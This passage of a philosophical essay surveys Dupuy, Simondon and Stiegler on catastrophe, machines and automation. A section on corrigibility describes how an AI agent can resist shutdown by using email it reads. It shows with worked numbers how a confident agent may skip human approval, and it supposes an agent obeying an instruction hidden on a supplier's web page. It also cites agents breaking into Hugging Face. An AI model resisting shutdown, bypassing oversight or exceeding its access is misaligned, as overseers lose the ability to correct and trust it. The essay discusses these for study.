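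Cold War history supports the modest part of this. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, denied that deterrence had saved humanity. "We lucked out," he told the film-maker Errol Morris, and he thought the world had come within inches of disaster twenty or thirty times, according to Inference's *mad made world*. The strategist Bernard Brodie observed in 1973 that deterrence works well partly because people fear that it may fail. But a small risk adds up when it is repeated. If 25 such occasions each carried a 5 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time was only about 28 per cent. Dupuy does not say what period his ε covers.

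Dupuy's metaphysics is harder to defend because the economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how an uncertain threat can deter under the ordinary conception of time. In his account, the risk that a crisis might get out of hand is enough to deter an aggressor, even if nobody believes that a ruined country would choose to retaliate. Suppose that an aggressor values a victory at 1 and a nuclear war at −1,000, and that a provocation leads to war with probability p and to victory otherwise. The expected value of the provocation is then (1 − p) − 1,000p, which is negative when p is above roughly one in a thousand.

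A small chance of an accident therefore deters, much as Dupuy says, but zero is not a special case, because a chance of one in ten thousand also fails to deter. Schelling's p differs from ε, since p measures what one provocation may lead to, while ε measures the chance that war comes in spite of deterrence. Still, Schelling's account explains how fear of an accident can keep the peace, and it does not require a fixed future. The comparison with quantum mechanics doesn't help much either. Physicists have evidence for superpositions because the states interfere with each other measurably, and Dupuy doesn't identify any comparable effect.

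### Newcomb's problem

Dupuy developed projected time partly through a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A person faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. The transparent box contains 1,000 dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if he foresaw that the person would take it alone, or left it empty if he foresaw that they would take both.

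One-boxers reason that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. On average, taking one box pays better if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Two-boxers reply that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and that either way taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more than taking one.

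Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy argue in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2015) that both groups are rational and differ only in what they assume. Two-boxers hold the prediction fixed while they consider their options. One-boxers assume that if they had chosen differently, the predictor would have foreseen that as well. Neither group believes that a choice can cause something in the past. The dependence that one-boxers assume is counterfactual and can hold without causation. Some alignment researchers have developed similar decision theories.

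The paper describes this point as unsettled among philosophers, and the rest of the argument depends on it. A two-boxer can accept that the predictor is never wrong and still insist that the contents of the box would have been the same if she had taken the other option.

### The baker and the customer

The assurance game applies the same idea to a transaction between two people. *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (Fourny 2018) gives the example of Peter, a baker who can hand Mary a loaf or refuse. If he hands it over, she can pay or leave without paying. The numbers below measure how much each of them likes each outcome.

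| Outcome | Peter | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Peter refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Peter hands over the loaf and Mary pays | 1 | 1 |
| Peter hands over the loaf and Mary doesn't pay | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction, which starts with the last decision. Once Mary has the loaf, she gets 2 by leaving and only 1 by paying, so she leaves. Peter foresees this and refuses, since 0 is better than −1. Both end up with 0, although both would have preferred the sale.

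Under perfect prediction, the players look for an outcome that they could both foresee and still bring about. Suppose Mary takes the loaf without paying. Peter would have foreseen this and refused, so she would never have had the loaf. The players rule out this outcome because it contradicts itself. Only a refusal and a sale remain, and Peter prefers the sale. Mary pays because she thinks she would not be holding the bread if she were someone who would not pay.

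A critic will say that she is holding it. Peter has already trusted her, and if she walked out now, his prediction would simply turn out wrong. The theory rules this out by assuming that players predict one another correctly in every possible case, not only the actual one. Real bakers sometimes misjudge customers, so a real Mary who reasoned this way would be relying on a false belief, even if it left both of them better off.

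### What the theorems establish

Fourny and colleagues prove that a game has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium if two players take turns, the number of moves is finite, each player sees all earlier moves, nothing happens by chance and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. Both players must be rational, reason like one-boxers and know this about each other. Fourny and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Dupuy had conjectured all of this in 2000.

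The result has limits even as mathematics. A Pareto optimal outcome can be very unequal, and the perfect prediction equilibrium is not always better for both players than the result of backward induction. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) extends the idea to games in which players choose at the same time, such as the prisoner's dilemma. These games have at most one equilibrium of this kind, and some have none.

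Fourny defends the theory partly as a description of honest people, who pay bakers even when nobody would catch them. But conscience, or wanting to shop there again, explains that more simply. A better test is a game in which two players take turns either taking a growing pot of money or leaving it for the other. By backward induction, the first player should take the pot immediately, whereas under perfect prediction both should let it grow to the end. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had people play a four-move version for money in 1992. About 7 per cent of the games ended at the first move, and in about 5 per cent the players left the pot every time. Most games ended somewhere in between, so neither theory described the players well.

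Fourny quotes a 2009 comment by the Stanford economist David Kreps in support of an alternative theory. Responding to a talk by the philosopher John Dupré, Kreps saw no reason to "privilege one universal model of behavior" by calling it rational. His comment supports having more than one theory of rational choice but does not endorse this one.

The proof shows that people who reason as if others could perfectly foresee their choices have a consistent way to choose. It does not show that time is a loop. Fourny, following Dupuy, points out that the players only have to believe in the prediction, whether or not the belief is true. People living in ordinary branching time could hold that belief, so the theorem is compatible with both looped and branching time. It does answer the critics' objection that projected time is incoherent, at least for games without chance.

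The exclusion of chance is a serious limitation, because Dupuy's solution to the problem of catastrophe depends on an accident. A simple deterrence game shows the difficulty. An aggressor can attack or stay at home, which gives both sides 0. If he attacks, the defender can surrender, which gives the aggressor 1 and the defender −1, or retaliate, which gives both −2. Under perfect prediction, retaliation cannot be the outcome, since the aggressor would have foreseen it and stayed at home. That leaves peace or surrender, and the aggressor prefers surrender, so he attacks.

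The reasoning that saves the baker's sale therefore removes the threat that was supposed to keep the peace. Dupuy had described this paradox, in which a perfectly effective deterrent disappears from the future and stops working. He introduced ε to repair it, but the theorems do not cover games with accidents, so the part of his theory that people most need for avoiding catastrophe has no proof.

### The dispute with the collapse theorists

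In 2015 the French writers Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens founded what they called collapsology, the study of the coming collapse of industrial civilisation. They drew on Dupuy, but he rejected their approach. According to *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time* (Declerck and Macraigne, 2025), he objects that they treat the collapse as a certainty guaranteed by scientific data. He agrees that people will take a catastrophe seriously only if it looks inevitable, but he thinks the prospect will paralyse them unless some indeterminacy remains.

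Declerck and Macraigne consider the dispute largely a misunderstanding, for which both sides are responsible. The practical difference does seem small. A reader told that disaster is inevitable but also partly indeterminate may well remember only that it is inevitable. Critics in Sesame (2021) attack the collapse theorists for claiming that there is no real alternative to collapse. They argue that this story shapes what people do, individually and together, so choosing it is a political act. An article in Le Monde asks whether endless prophecies of doom discourage people from fighting the damage already under way. Dupuy shares this fear of fatalism, but whether ε prevents fatalism is a psychological question that his argument can't settle.

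### False alarms

In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, Dupuy (2022) retells a parable by the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot to explain why people relax when a disaster fails to arrive. A sailor travels in permanent fog through a region where some waters are ponds, some are lakes and a few are oceans. The longer he sails without seeing the far shore, the more reason he has to think that he is on an ocean and that the shore is a long way off.

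If the chance that a crossing takes more than t days is 1/t², a sailor who has been out for 10 days should expect 10 more on average, and after 100 days he should expect 100 more. He is therefore most confident of having a long way to go just before the shore appears. Dupuy thinks this is how speculators feel in a bubble, and how the swindler Bernard Madoff felt as new clients kept coming. Dupuy concludes that optimists ought to be doomsayers, since each success gives them better reasons for a confidence that will eventually prove wrong.

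This works for Madoff, who knew that his scheme had to end. It is less convincing for technology in general, because critics of doomsaying dispute that a catastrophe is coming at all. Dupuy remarks that the United Nations' climate panel has been giving the world a few years to act for many years now, so the deadline seems to keep receding. He attributes this to uncertainty about when the catastrophe will come, but a sceptic would see a series of false alarms. We can't tell who is right from the deadlines alone, but temperature records can help, and they have followed the mainstream projections fairly closely.

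Dupuy also observes that if people prevent a catastrophe, it stays in the realm of the impossible, and their efforts look useless in retrospect. The year 2000 computer bug is an example. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of a year. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the danger had been a myth. Some countries that had prepared much less also had few failures. This suggests that part of the effort was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that others had corrected.

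Such comparisons depend on asking what would have happened without the repairs, a question that makes sense in occurring time. In projected time, however, a disaster that never came could not have come. A prophet who had saved everybody would then have no answer to people who said there had been nothing to fear. This is a problem for a theory meant to help with public decisions, because citizens need to be able to tell good warnings from bad ones.

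Believing in a disaster can also help to cause it. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An officer who thought nuclear war was destined to happen would have had more reason to believe the warning. Dupuy recognises this problem in finance, where he says a crisis begins when someone foresees and announces it. Enlightened doomsaying therefore suits a cracked dam, which people repair if they expect it to burst, much better than a bank, which fails if people expect it to. Nuclear war, Dupuy's own model, resembles both cases, because fear of it can make leaders cautious but can also lead them to shoot first in a crisis.

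### Slow disasters and frightened optimists

By 2022 Dupuy was at least as worried about a long decline as about a sudden end. His example is Easter Island. In Jared Diamond's famous version, the islanders cut down all their trees and their society collapsed. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo blame rats, which arrived in the settlers' canoes and ate the palms' roots, and they admire the islanders for adapting. Dupuy finds this version more frightening, because people lost their forests, their sea fishing and their gods and got used to it. He thinks adaptation is the most likely response to climate change. Belief in a future catastrophe is a poor defence against this kind of decline, because there is no single moment to fear.

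He also borrows an argument from the investor Peter Thiel about why markets become wildly optimistic. If investors privately give global capitalism a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and a share will be worth 100 dollars if it does, the share should be worth about 10 dollars now. But if they refuse to think about the other 90 per cent, they will pay close to 100 dollars, because the share is worth that much in every future they consider. Dupuy concludes that hidden doomsaying drives the boom. He rightly calls the argument conjectural. Ignoring the end of capitalism makes sense when choosing between two shares that would both become worthless, but it does not explain why anyone would pay 100 dollars for a share when they could spend the money now.

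### Cybernetics, nanotechnology and AI

Dupuy was a historian of cybernetics before he became a philosopher of catastrophe. *The Mechanization of the Mind*, his book on the origins of cognitive science and AI, is largely about the Macy conferences. At these ten meetings, held between 1946 and 1953, mathematicians, engineers, psychologists and anthropologists discussed feedback in machines, brains and societies.

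Dupuy argues that the founders of cybernetics were less interested in making machines human than in showing that the human mind is a machine. That complicates Heidegger's view of cybernetics as the height of the will to mastery. If the mind is only a mechanism, so is the mind of the engineer who gains power over it, and it is no longer clear who the master is supposed to be.

Dupuy also worked on a mathematical version of a question close to Ellul's. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had conjectured that the more rigidly each member of a group responds to the others, the less influence each has on the whole, so that the group seems to its members to move by itself. Dupuy, Moshe Koppel and Henri Atlan proved a version of this in 1987. Their result shows how a society could feel autonomous to the people in it even if only their own predictable reactions drive it. It also implies that they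 could regain some influence by becoming less predictable, which is more practical guidance than Ellul offered.

Dupuy also applied his ideas to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He contributed a paper on complexity and uncertainty to the risk analysis that the European Commission published after a workshop in Brussels in March 2004. In it he argued that some engineers now wanted to set off processes that would organise themselves and then see what happened. These engineers would be giving up control on purpose, unlike the sorcerer's apprentice, who lost it through incompetence. Dupuy and the physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum proposed replacing precaution with an "ongoing normative assessment", in which people would keep revising a shared picture of the future and judging their present choices by it.

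The Commission heard the proposal but did not adopt it. Its 2008 code of conduct for nanotechnology research lists precaution among its principles. The dangers regulators have since dealt with are more ordinary than those Dupuy had in mind. In 2022 the European Union banned the use in food of titanium dioxide, a white pigment that contains very small particles, because its food safety agency could no longer rule out damage to DNA. That decision followed the usual precautionary steps. Self-organising machines like those he feared have not appeared, although his point about engineers' aims does not depend on whether the engineers succeed.

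Dupuy says little about AI. In 2022 he listed it, with synthetic biology and nanobiotechnology, among the technologies on the path that transhumanists hope will lead beyond the human condition. He compares this path to a spiral towards the eye of a cyclone, which is calm but surrounded by the most violent winds. In his account, transhumanists admit that the path maximises the risk of extinction but consider refusing it just as fatal, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes never reaching a posthuman future. Dupuy reads the definition reasonably, but he leaves out Bostrom's advice to slow down harmful technologies and put avoiding catastrophe before any other gain.

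## Simondon on how machines develop and how people should live with them

Gilbert Simondon thought that people knew too little about machines. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon (1958) compares the way educated people treat machines to the way xenophobes treat foreigners. He argues that educated people see machines as useful matter with no meaning of its own, but also suspect them of being robots that may turn on their users. So they talk of putting machines in the service of man, as if enslaving machines would prevent them from rebelling.

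Simondon blamed the same ignorance for the dream of mastery through machines. Someone who wants to dominate other people imagines a thinking machine that will do it for him while he shelters behind it. Simondon said that no such robot exists. He argued that educated people would not attribute good or bad intentions to the figures in a painting, yet they speak of machines that threaten humanity. Two years earlier, Anders had described T., who hid his hands from the machines at an exhibition. On Simondon's view, T. needed someone to take the covers off the machines and explain how they worked.

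This criticism is fair to films about evil robots, but it misses the alignment argument, which does not give machines feelings or hostile intentions.

### The cooling fins

Simondon calls the development of a machine concretization. He calls the early petrol engine "abstract" because its designers gave each part one job and treated it as separate from the rest. He compares the parts to people who work in turn without getting to know each other. For instance, burning fuel heats the cylinder head, so builders added metal fins to the outside, and these fins only released heat into the passing air.

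The fins on early engines only cooled the cylinder head, but on later engines they also serve as ribs that stop it from buckling under gas pressure. A ribbed head can be thinner than a smooth one of the same stiffness, and heat escapes faster through thinner metal, so the ribs improve cooling as well. Simondon calls the later engine more concrete because its parts do several jobs and support each other. The best fin position for stiffness is still not quite the best for air flow, and he measures technical progress by how far designers reduce such conflicts.

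A more concrete machine is not better for every purpose. The engine of 1910 could stand more heat than the engine of 1956, and old engines from worn-out cars still ran reliably in fishing boats.

Simondon thought that real progress came in leaps, when an inventor redistributed the functions among the parts, and that small improvements could hide the need for a leap. His example is an X-ray tube in which electrons strike a metal target. About 99 per cent of their energy turns into heat, so engineers made the target rotate to spread the heat over a larger area. If the rotation stops, the target starts to melt almost at once. The engineers therefore added a relay that applies the high voltage only when current is flowing to the target's motor. But current can still flow to the motor when its axle has broken, so the relay is not enough and another safeguard is needed.

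AI companies do something similar when they use separate programs to screen a language model's requests and answers for dangerous content. By Simondon's standard this is a minor improvement, because the model itself can still produce the dangerous answer. He did not think such devices useless, and a hospital with that X-ray tube would certainly want the relay.

### A machine and its surroundings

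Some machines can work only in surroundings that their own operation helps to create, which Simondon calls the associated milieu. His famous example, as Barthélémy (2012) notes in *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, is a turbine invented by the French engineer Jean Guimbal. Guimbal put the generator of a hydroelectric plant inside the water pipe, in a casing filled with pressurized oil. The water drives the turbine and carries away the generator's heat. The oil insulates and lubricates the generator, takes its heat to the casing and keeps the water out. The generator is so small for its power that it would burn out in open air.

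Heidegger had used a hydroelectric plant to show how technology reduces a river to a supplier of energy. Simondon described the river at the same kind of plant as part of a well-made machine. Both descriptions can be true of one plant. Simondon's is much more useful to an engineer, but it leaves out anyone whose fields the reservoir floods.

Simondon used the word "individualization" for the way a machine becomes an individual together with its surroundings, although some commentators call this technical individuation. The idea draws on his main doctoral thesis, which gives a general theory of how individuals of any kind come into being, a process he called individuation. Aristotle had explained an individual thing as matter that receives a form, as clay does in a brick mould. Simondon objected that this explanation starts with two finished ingredients and skips the process that joins them.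 He preferred the example of a crystal growing in a supersaturated solution. Such a solution holds more dissolved material than it can keep for long, so a tiny seed is enough to start a crystal, and the surrounding liquid changes as the crystal grows. A passage quoted in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) defines individuation as a "partial and relative resolution" of an incompatibility within a system.

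Simondon held that living things are concrete from the beginning, whereas a machine only moves toward concreteness, and only because a living inventor has a purpose in mind. He therefore did not conclude that machines are alive, and he disagreed with cybernetics on this point.

### Automation and the conductor

A music box can play only the tunes on its cylinder. Simondon pointed out that a computer of the 1950s could find cube roots or translate a simple text, depending on its program. He explained the difference by the margin of indeterminacy, meaning the part of a machine's behaviour that its construction leaves open for outside information to settle. He called a machine with such a margin an open machine.

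For this reason he considered full automation a fairly low grade of technical perfection. Designers have to give up many of a machine's possible uses to make it automatic, and he thought they usually did so for economic or social reasons. He considered the perfect automaton a contradiction, since it would have no margin but would still have to receive information.

Open machines need someone to coordinate them, and Simondon compares this person to an orchestra conductor. A conductor sets the tempo but adjusts it to what he hears, and the players influence one another through him. He can do this only because he understands the music as well as they do. Simondon writes that people make machines compatible more than they govern them (quoted in Crevoisier and Widmaier, 2023, *Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)*, a course for French teachers).

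Simondon doubted that either a worker who repeats one operation all day or an owner who thinks about costs would reach this understanding. He hoped for a new profession, the mechanologist, and wanted every child to learn about self-regulation as well as mathematical theorems. *Introduction to Simondon*, published by the journal *Radical Philosophy*, describes his political aim as a "social pedagogy of technics". He had some experience of this, having taught physics as well as Greek, Latin and philosophy at a school in Tours.

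### Testing a neural network

A trained neural network does very well on openness. A language model accepts almost any text, and the wording of the request determines whether it translates, summarises or writes a program.

Neural networks only partly fit Simondon's idea of concreteness. Training adjusts all the connections together, and researchers have found that one artificial neuron often takes part in several unrelated tasks, much as a fin on an engine cylinder both cools and stiffens it. But many networks still work after some of their connections are removed. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues cut a well-known image-recognition network from 61 million connections to 6.7 million, retrained the rest and lost no accuracy. Simondon also expected a machine to become more concrete as its makers came to understand every effect of every part. Nobody designs the individual connections in a network,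 and researchers can explain only some of what they do.

A large network also depends heavily on human care. Simondon's example of an artificial object is a greenhouse flower that gardeners have bred for its petals until it can no longer make seeds. He thought it was artificial because people have to keep protecting it. A model that runs only in a data centre with constant power, cooling and repairs is closer to this flower than to the turbine in the river.

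Current AI systems challenge Simondon most on the subject of learning. *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon* (Alombert, 2024) reprints part of a supplementary note that Simondon wrote at about the time of his two main books. In it he contrasts *dressage*, the drilling of an animal, with real learning. In his view, a machine that adapts is being drilled, because its error signal brings it closer to a fixed target, and it becomes more stereotyped and more closely tied to one environment. A being that learns becomes readier for different environments through abrupt changes of structure, which happen when it has taken in more than its old structure can hold. He wrote that an automaton never changes its structure, because that structure determines in advance what kind of information it can acquire.

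Developers train a language model with the kind of error signal Simondon describes. A program compares the model's predicted next word with the actual one and adjusts the model's connections to reduce the error. Yet the trained model is not stereotyped, since it can do many tasks nobody specifically trained it for. The adjustments also change its structure in an important way.

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described small networks that memorised examples of arithmetic and then, after much more training, suddenly began to solve new ones. The following year Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network and found that it had gradually built up a method of addition based on trigonometry, then discarded the memorised answers. Drilling had produced much of what Simondon attributed only to learning, although the network changed more gradually inside than its sudden improvement suggested.

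The network's target stayed the same throughout. People can change their aims during their lives, whereas a machine can only malfunction, and Simondon cared about this difference most. He wrote that the best calculating machine has less reality than an ignorant slave, because the slave can revolt.

### Recent readings

Scholars who apply Simondon to AI disagree about how far his concepts of individuation and openness fit. Coté and Aires (2025) describe the whole life of an AI system as individuation. In their account, data, architecture and parameters are the initial potentials, training and tuning turn them into a coherent model, and the finished model keeps some potential for further change. This fits practice, since developers often adapt a model after its main training. But it would also fit almost any product that starts as raw materials and remains adjustable.

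In *On the individuation of complex computational models*, Aires (2025) gives a better reason for using the theory. She argues that it might "de-individuate" AI by breaking up the apparently finished object, so that people look at its data and how it operates. In *AI after Simondon*, Iapaolo, Aires and Rella (2026) similarly prefer to study AI as a process that extends across its technical and social surroundings rather than as a set of almost human actors.

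Alombert uses Simondon more critically. In a conference abstract published in a collection from CFUL (2024), the philosophy centre of the University of Lisbon, she uses his objections to cybernetic analogies against "so-called" generative artificial intelligences. In *Proletarianization of the Mind*, Nony (2024) goes further and describes AI as a closed system in which machines now collect data for other machines to use, often before the people concerned have recognised it as information. She calls the result a dissociated milieu, and draws on Stiegler as much as on Simondon.

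Nony and Coté and Aires are partly discussing different things. Coté and Aires start from the model and how it forms, while Nony starts from the platforms that gather data and influence behaviour. A chatbot can be open to whatever a user types even when the company's collection of that user's data is closed to the user.

There is also a risk that readers will make Simondon's vocabulary fit any subject. In *Comment hériter de Simondon*, Stengers (2002) warned of a "Simondonian magic" that distracts readers from testing his claims. This criticism does not apply to his claim about the cooling fins, which an engineer could test. It is much harder to say what would count against describing an AI system's training as individuation.

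### The open machine and the correctable agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to order supplies. To be an open machine in a useful sense, the agent would have to keep a record that people can read, stop before large payments and accept new instructions halfway through a task. A buyer who understands how the agent compares suppliers can then act as its conductor, while one who just clicks "approve" two hundred times a day is more like the worker who repeats one operation.

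Alignment researchers call a similar aim corrigibility. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. Two years later Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* how uncertainty about what people want can give a system a reason to cooperate.

Suppose the agent thinks an order has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 units to the company and a 40 per cent chance of costing it 10. Placing the order immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 units. If the agent first asks a buyer who knows whether the order is good and will block a bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6 units, so it should ask.

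Now suppose that the agent has gathered more evidence and is 99 per cent sure that the order is good. Going ahead is worth 9.8 units, and asking a perfect buyer is worth 9.9. If the buyer mistakenly blocks even 2 per cent of good orders, asking is worth only about 9.7, so the agent does better by going ahead without asking. It no longer has a reason to accept correction because it has become confident, even though it may be wrong.

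Simondon's supplementary note describes a machine that uses the results of its earlier steps to narrow its own margin of indeterminacy. He thought such a machine adapts but becomes more rigid. The mathematics gives alignment researchers a more practical reason to worry about this narrowing.

However, a machine can be open to information without being open to correction. An agent that reads a company's email might learn that someone plans to switch it off, and use that information to prevent it. An agent can also be too open, and obey an instruction that a swindler has hidden on a supplier's web page. A corrigible agent accepts correction from the right people and does not interfere with their means of correcting it. Simondon gave a human the job of regulating the margin, as a conductor directs an orchestra, but he never considered a machine that could gain by interfering with that person.

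### Means, ownership and access

The machines Simondon describes do not choose their own means. An engineer decides what an engine's cooling fins will do, for example. He inferred that machines cannot revolt because they cannot change their ends, but an agent that plans its own steps can do serious harm while its end stays the same. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they needed only a plan in which breaking in seemed useful, not a new purpose of their own. Simondon would have to call this a malfunction. That is accurate enough, but unlike an overheating engine, a system that gains by avoiding correction might obstruct the people trying to fix it.

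A different objection is that Simondon says little about ownership and power. According to Barthélémy, Simondon criticised Marx for overlooking a deeper kind of alienation than the kind caused by private property. A worker whom the factory has reduced to a machine's assistant suffers under communism too, and even owners are alienated if they do not understand what they own. Simondon also held that technical causes matter more than economic ones in the evolution of machines, citing aviation, where safety and weight leave little room for fashion. But he saw that commerce influenced other machines, such as cars. Some carmakers removed the starting handle and advertised this as progress, although it left drivers dependent on the battery.

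Angelini (2022), in *Technologie, milieu et travail vivant*, finds ambiguities in how Simondon relates technical development to living activity. Bardin (2019), in *Sur la technicité de la philosophie*, offers a partial defence. He reads Simondon's philosophy as a political technique because it aims to reform culture, which regulates society. This makes Simondon a political thinker, but the reform still relies heavily on schools.

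Even a thorough education in neural networks does not enable someone to inspect a model if the company that built it keeps the details secret. For such models, the European Commission's power to demand documents and run its own tests will do more for openness than teaching people about feedback, provided that the Commission's inspectors have been taught about it themselves.

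## Stiegler on automation and the loss of knowledge

Simondon hoped people would learn how machines work, but Bernard Stiegler, who drew heavily on him, worried about what people forget once a machine does the work for them. A driver can understand how satellite navigation works and still be unable to find the way home without it. Stiegler thought such losses had begun with manual workers, spread to everyday life and finally reached the judgment of scientists and officials.

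Stiegler studied philosophy in prison, where he served five years from 1978 for armed robbery. He had little there besides books and his own notes, and he remained interested for the rest of his life in how written traces affect the person who keeps them.

### Memory outside the body

Stiegler starts from Husserl's account of hearing a melody. The note that has just sounded stays in mind while the next one begins. Otherwise, a listener would hear separate sounds rather than a tune. Husserl called this primary retention, and he called remembering the tune the next day secondary retention. Stiegler adds tertiary retention, which is memory that people have stored in an object, such as a score, a recording or a database. Even a stone axe is an example, because someone who picks it up can work out how to make another. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler traces the storing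 of memory in objects back at least two million years.

External memory also changes how the mind works. Before the phonograph, nobody could hear exactly the same performance twice. Someone who replays a record notices different things the second time, because the first hearing guides their attention. Stiegler concluded that there was never a purely natural human mind for technology to corrupt. He therefore objected only to particular ways of living with artificial memory.

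He called every such support a pharmakon, the Greek word for both remedy and poison. The word comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objected to the invention of writing because he feared that people would rely on marks, stop exercising their memory and seem wise without being so. Jacques Derrida, Stiegler's teacher, had written a famous essay on the passage. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein (2024), in *Bernard Stiegler*, asked Stiegler what he had added to Derrida's essay. Stiegler replied that Derrida had nothing positive to say about the pharmakon, whereas he himself wanted to know how to turn a poison into a remedy.

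His answer depends on a distinction between adoption and adaptation. A patient who takes the right dose of morphine for a short time adopts the drug, while one who only adjusts to it may end up an addict. The difference is knowledge, which for Stiegler includes the practical skill of a cook or a parent as well as science. He held that no pharmakon is bad in itself, "even the atomic bomb". Anders had thought nobody could want to live by the principle of such a weapon, and Stiegler's interviewers could hardly imagine a helpful use for one. Stiegler conceded that no general rule separates use from abuse. People therefore have to judge case by case, as a doctor can, which gives legislators little to write into law.

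### Three kinds of loss

For Marx, a proletarian owns nothing but the ability to work. Stiegler uses "proletarianization" for the loss of knowledge that follows when a skill passes into a machine and the person who had it learns nothing in return. This can happen to well-off people too. A bank manager who follows a credit score she cannot assess is in the same position as a weaver who minds a power loom.

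Stiegler describes three stages in the loss of knowledge. In the nineteenth century, factory machines took over the movements of manual workers. In the twentieth, television and advertising replaced people's own knowledge of how to live with ready-made habits. In the twenty-first, software finds patterns in data and people stop asking why the patterns hold. For this last stage he cites Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, who announced in 2008 that the flood of data was making the scientific method obsolete.

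Anderson was an unreliable source. Google launched a service that year to estimate the spread of flu from people's searches, with no theory of why they searched. By the winter of 2012–13, it was predicting about twice as many doctor's visits for flu-like illness as American health officials recorded. The failure supports Stiegler's view that correlation cannot replace understanding. But researchers noticed the error and published an explanation, so they had not lost the ability to theorise.

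He also thought that institutions no longer had time to respond. In his account, a new technology first disrupts existing habits and laws, and society then slowly builds new ones, as schools did around the printed book, but digital networks change too quickly for society to do this. As evidence, he noted that digital signals travel about four million times faster than nerve impulses, but the telegraph was also far faster than any nerve. The delay between a product's release and its regulation is better evidence. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and the European rules for the models behind it began to apply in August 2025.

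Stiegler thought that software could analyse, by sorting and classifying, but that people could not delegate interpretation to it, because interpreting means choosing between possibilities that the data leave open. A current chatbot will readily propose an unusual reading of a poem and defend it against a rival reading. Stiegler would call this calculation, but his claim is then about what counts as interpretation and is no longer a prediction about what machines will be unable to do.

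### How navigation passes into a machine

Sailors in the Marshall Islands used to make charts by tying sticks together to show how the islands bend the ocean swell. They studied these charts on land and left them behind when they sailed. The charts were tertiary retentions, and their use is a good example of adoption because it increased the sailors' own knowledge.

A driver who follows GPS directions turn by turn is usually adapting. The device stores the map, works out the route and announces each turn, so the driver can arrive without forming any picture of the area. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those with more lifetime GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in between had declined more. Thirteen people are too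 few to settle whether GPS use weakens spatial memory, though the heavier users did not seem to have started with a poorer sense of direction.

Drivers who rely on a phone app can lose the ability to judge which route is best, as well as the ability to find it. The app collects speeds from phones on the road and redirects thousands of drivers at once. None of them can check how it chose their route, and nobody has asked the residents of the side streets it sends them down. In January 2018 Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the bridge to Manhattan, closed about 60 streets to outsiders at rush hour to keep this traffic out. A judge struck down the rule that August. The town had spent months on it, far longer than the minutes an app needs to change its routes.

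People can also decide to keep a skill. *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026) discusses the French navy, which still starts its officers on a sailing ship. The United States Naval Academy brought back lessons in steering by the stars in 2015, years after dropping them, partly because an enemy could jam or hack satellite signals. Both navies had a reason to pay to teach a skill that their equipment had made unnecessary on an ordinary day, but most employers have no such reason.

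### A contributory income

*Automatic Society* (2015), Stiegler's main book on automation, opens with a newspaper forecast that automation could destroy half of all jobs in Belgium within twenty years. Stiegler saw an opportunity in this as well as a danger, because he distinguished employment from work. He used "employment" to mean carrying out a procedure that someone else has fixed, which is why a machine can take it over, and "work" to mean activity through which people develop their knowledge, paid or not. If machines took over employment, society could pay people to work in his sense.

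Halfway through those twenty years, more people had jobs in both Belgium and France than when he wrote, so the problem that a contributory income was supposed to solve had not yet arrived. The forecast may still come true because of AI.

Stiegler modelled the income on the French scheme for performing artists and technicians, which dates from 1936. An actor who has worked 507 hours in a year can draw benefits between engagements and use that time to rehearse or learn a part. Stiegler wanted to extend this to anyone who used the time to develop their abilities and then contributed to a project of value to the community. Unlike a basic income, his income would be conditional, so somebody would have to decide which projects counted. He said only that such value depends on the place and the observer.

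Stiegler had built two organisations to develop such ideas. In 2005 he and several friends founded Ars Industrialis, an association that campaigned for technologies that cultivate people's minds instead of capturing their attention. A year later he set up the Institut de recherche et d'innovation at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, where programmers and scholars built tools such as software for annotating films. The institute then joined Plaine Commune, a group of nine towns north of Paris with more than 400,000 inhabitants and high unemployment, in an experiment planned to last ten years.

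The best-known part of the experiment was a "contributory clinic" in Saint-Denis, where parents, health workers and researchers studied together how screens affected small children. The parents took part as investigators rather than patients, which fits Stiegler's idea of recovering knowledge. Nobody seems to have compared these families with similar families elsewhere. The contributory income appears never to have got beyond planning, and no published results show how many people would have taken it up, what they would have learned or whether they would have found work.

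Ireland has shown that such a test is possible. In 2022 it began paying 325 euros a week to 2,000 artists, chosen by lot from more than 8,000 eligible applicants, and it also followed a control group. The government's evaluators found that recipients spent more time on their art. This partly supports Stiegler's expectation that people with a secure income will develop their skills, although professional artists are the group most likely to do so. Plaine Commune offers no comparable evidence about other people.

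### Alombert and the pluralism of algorithms

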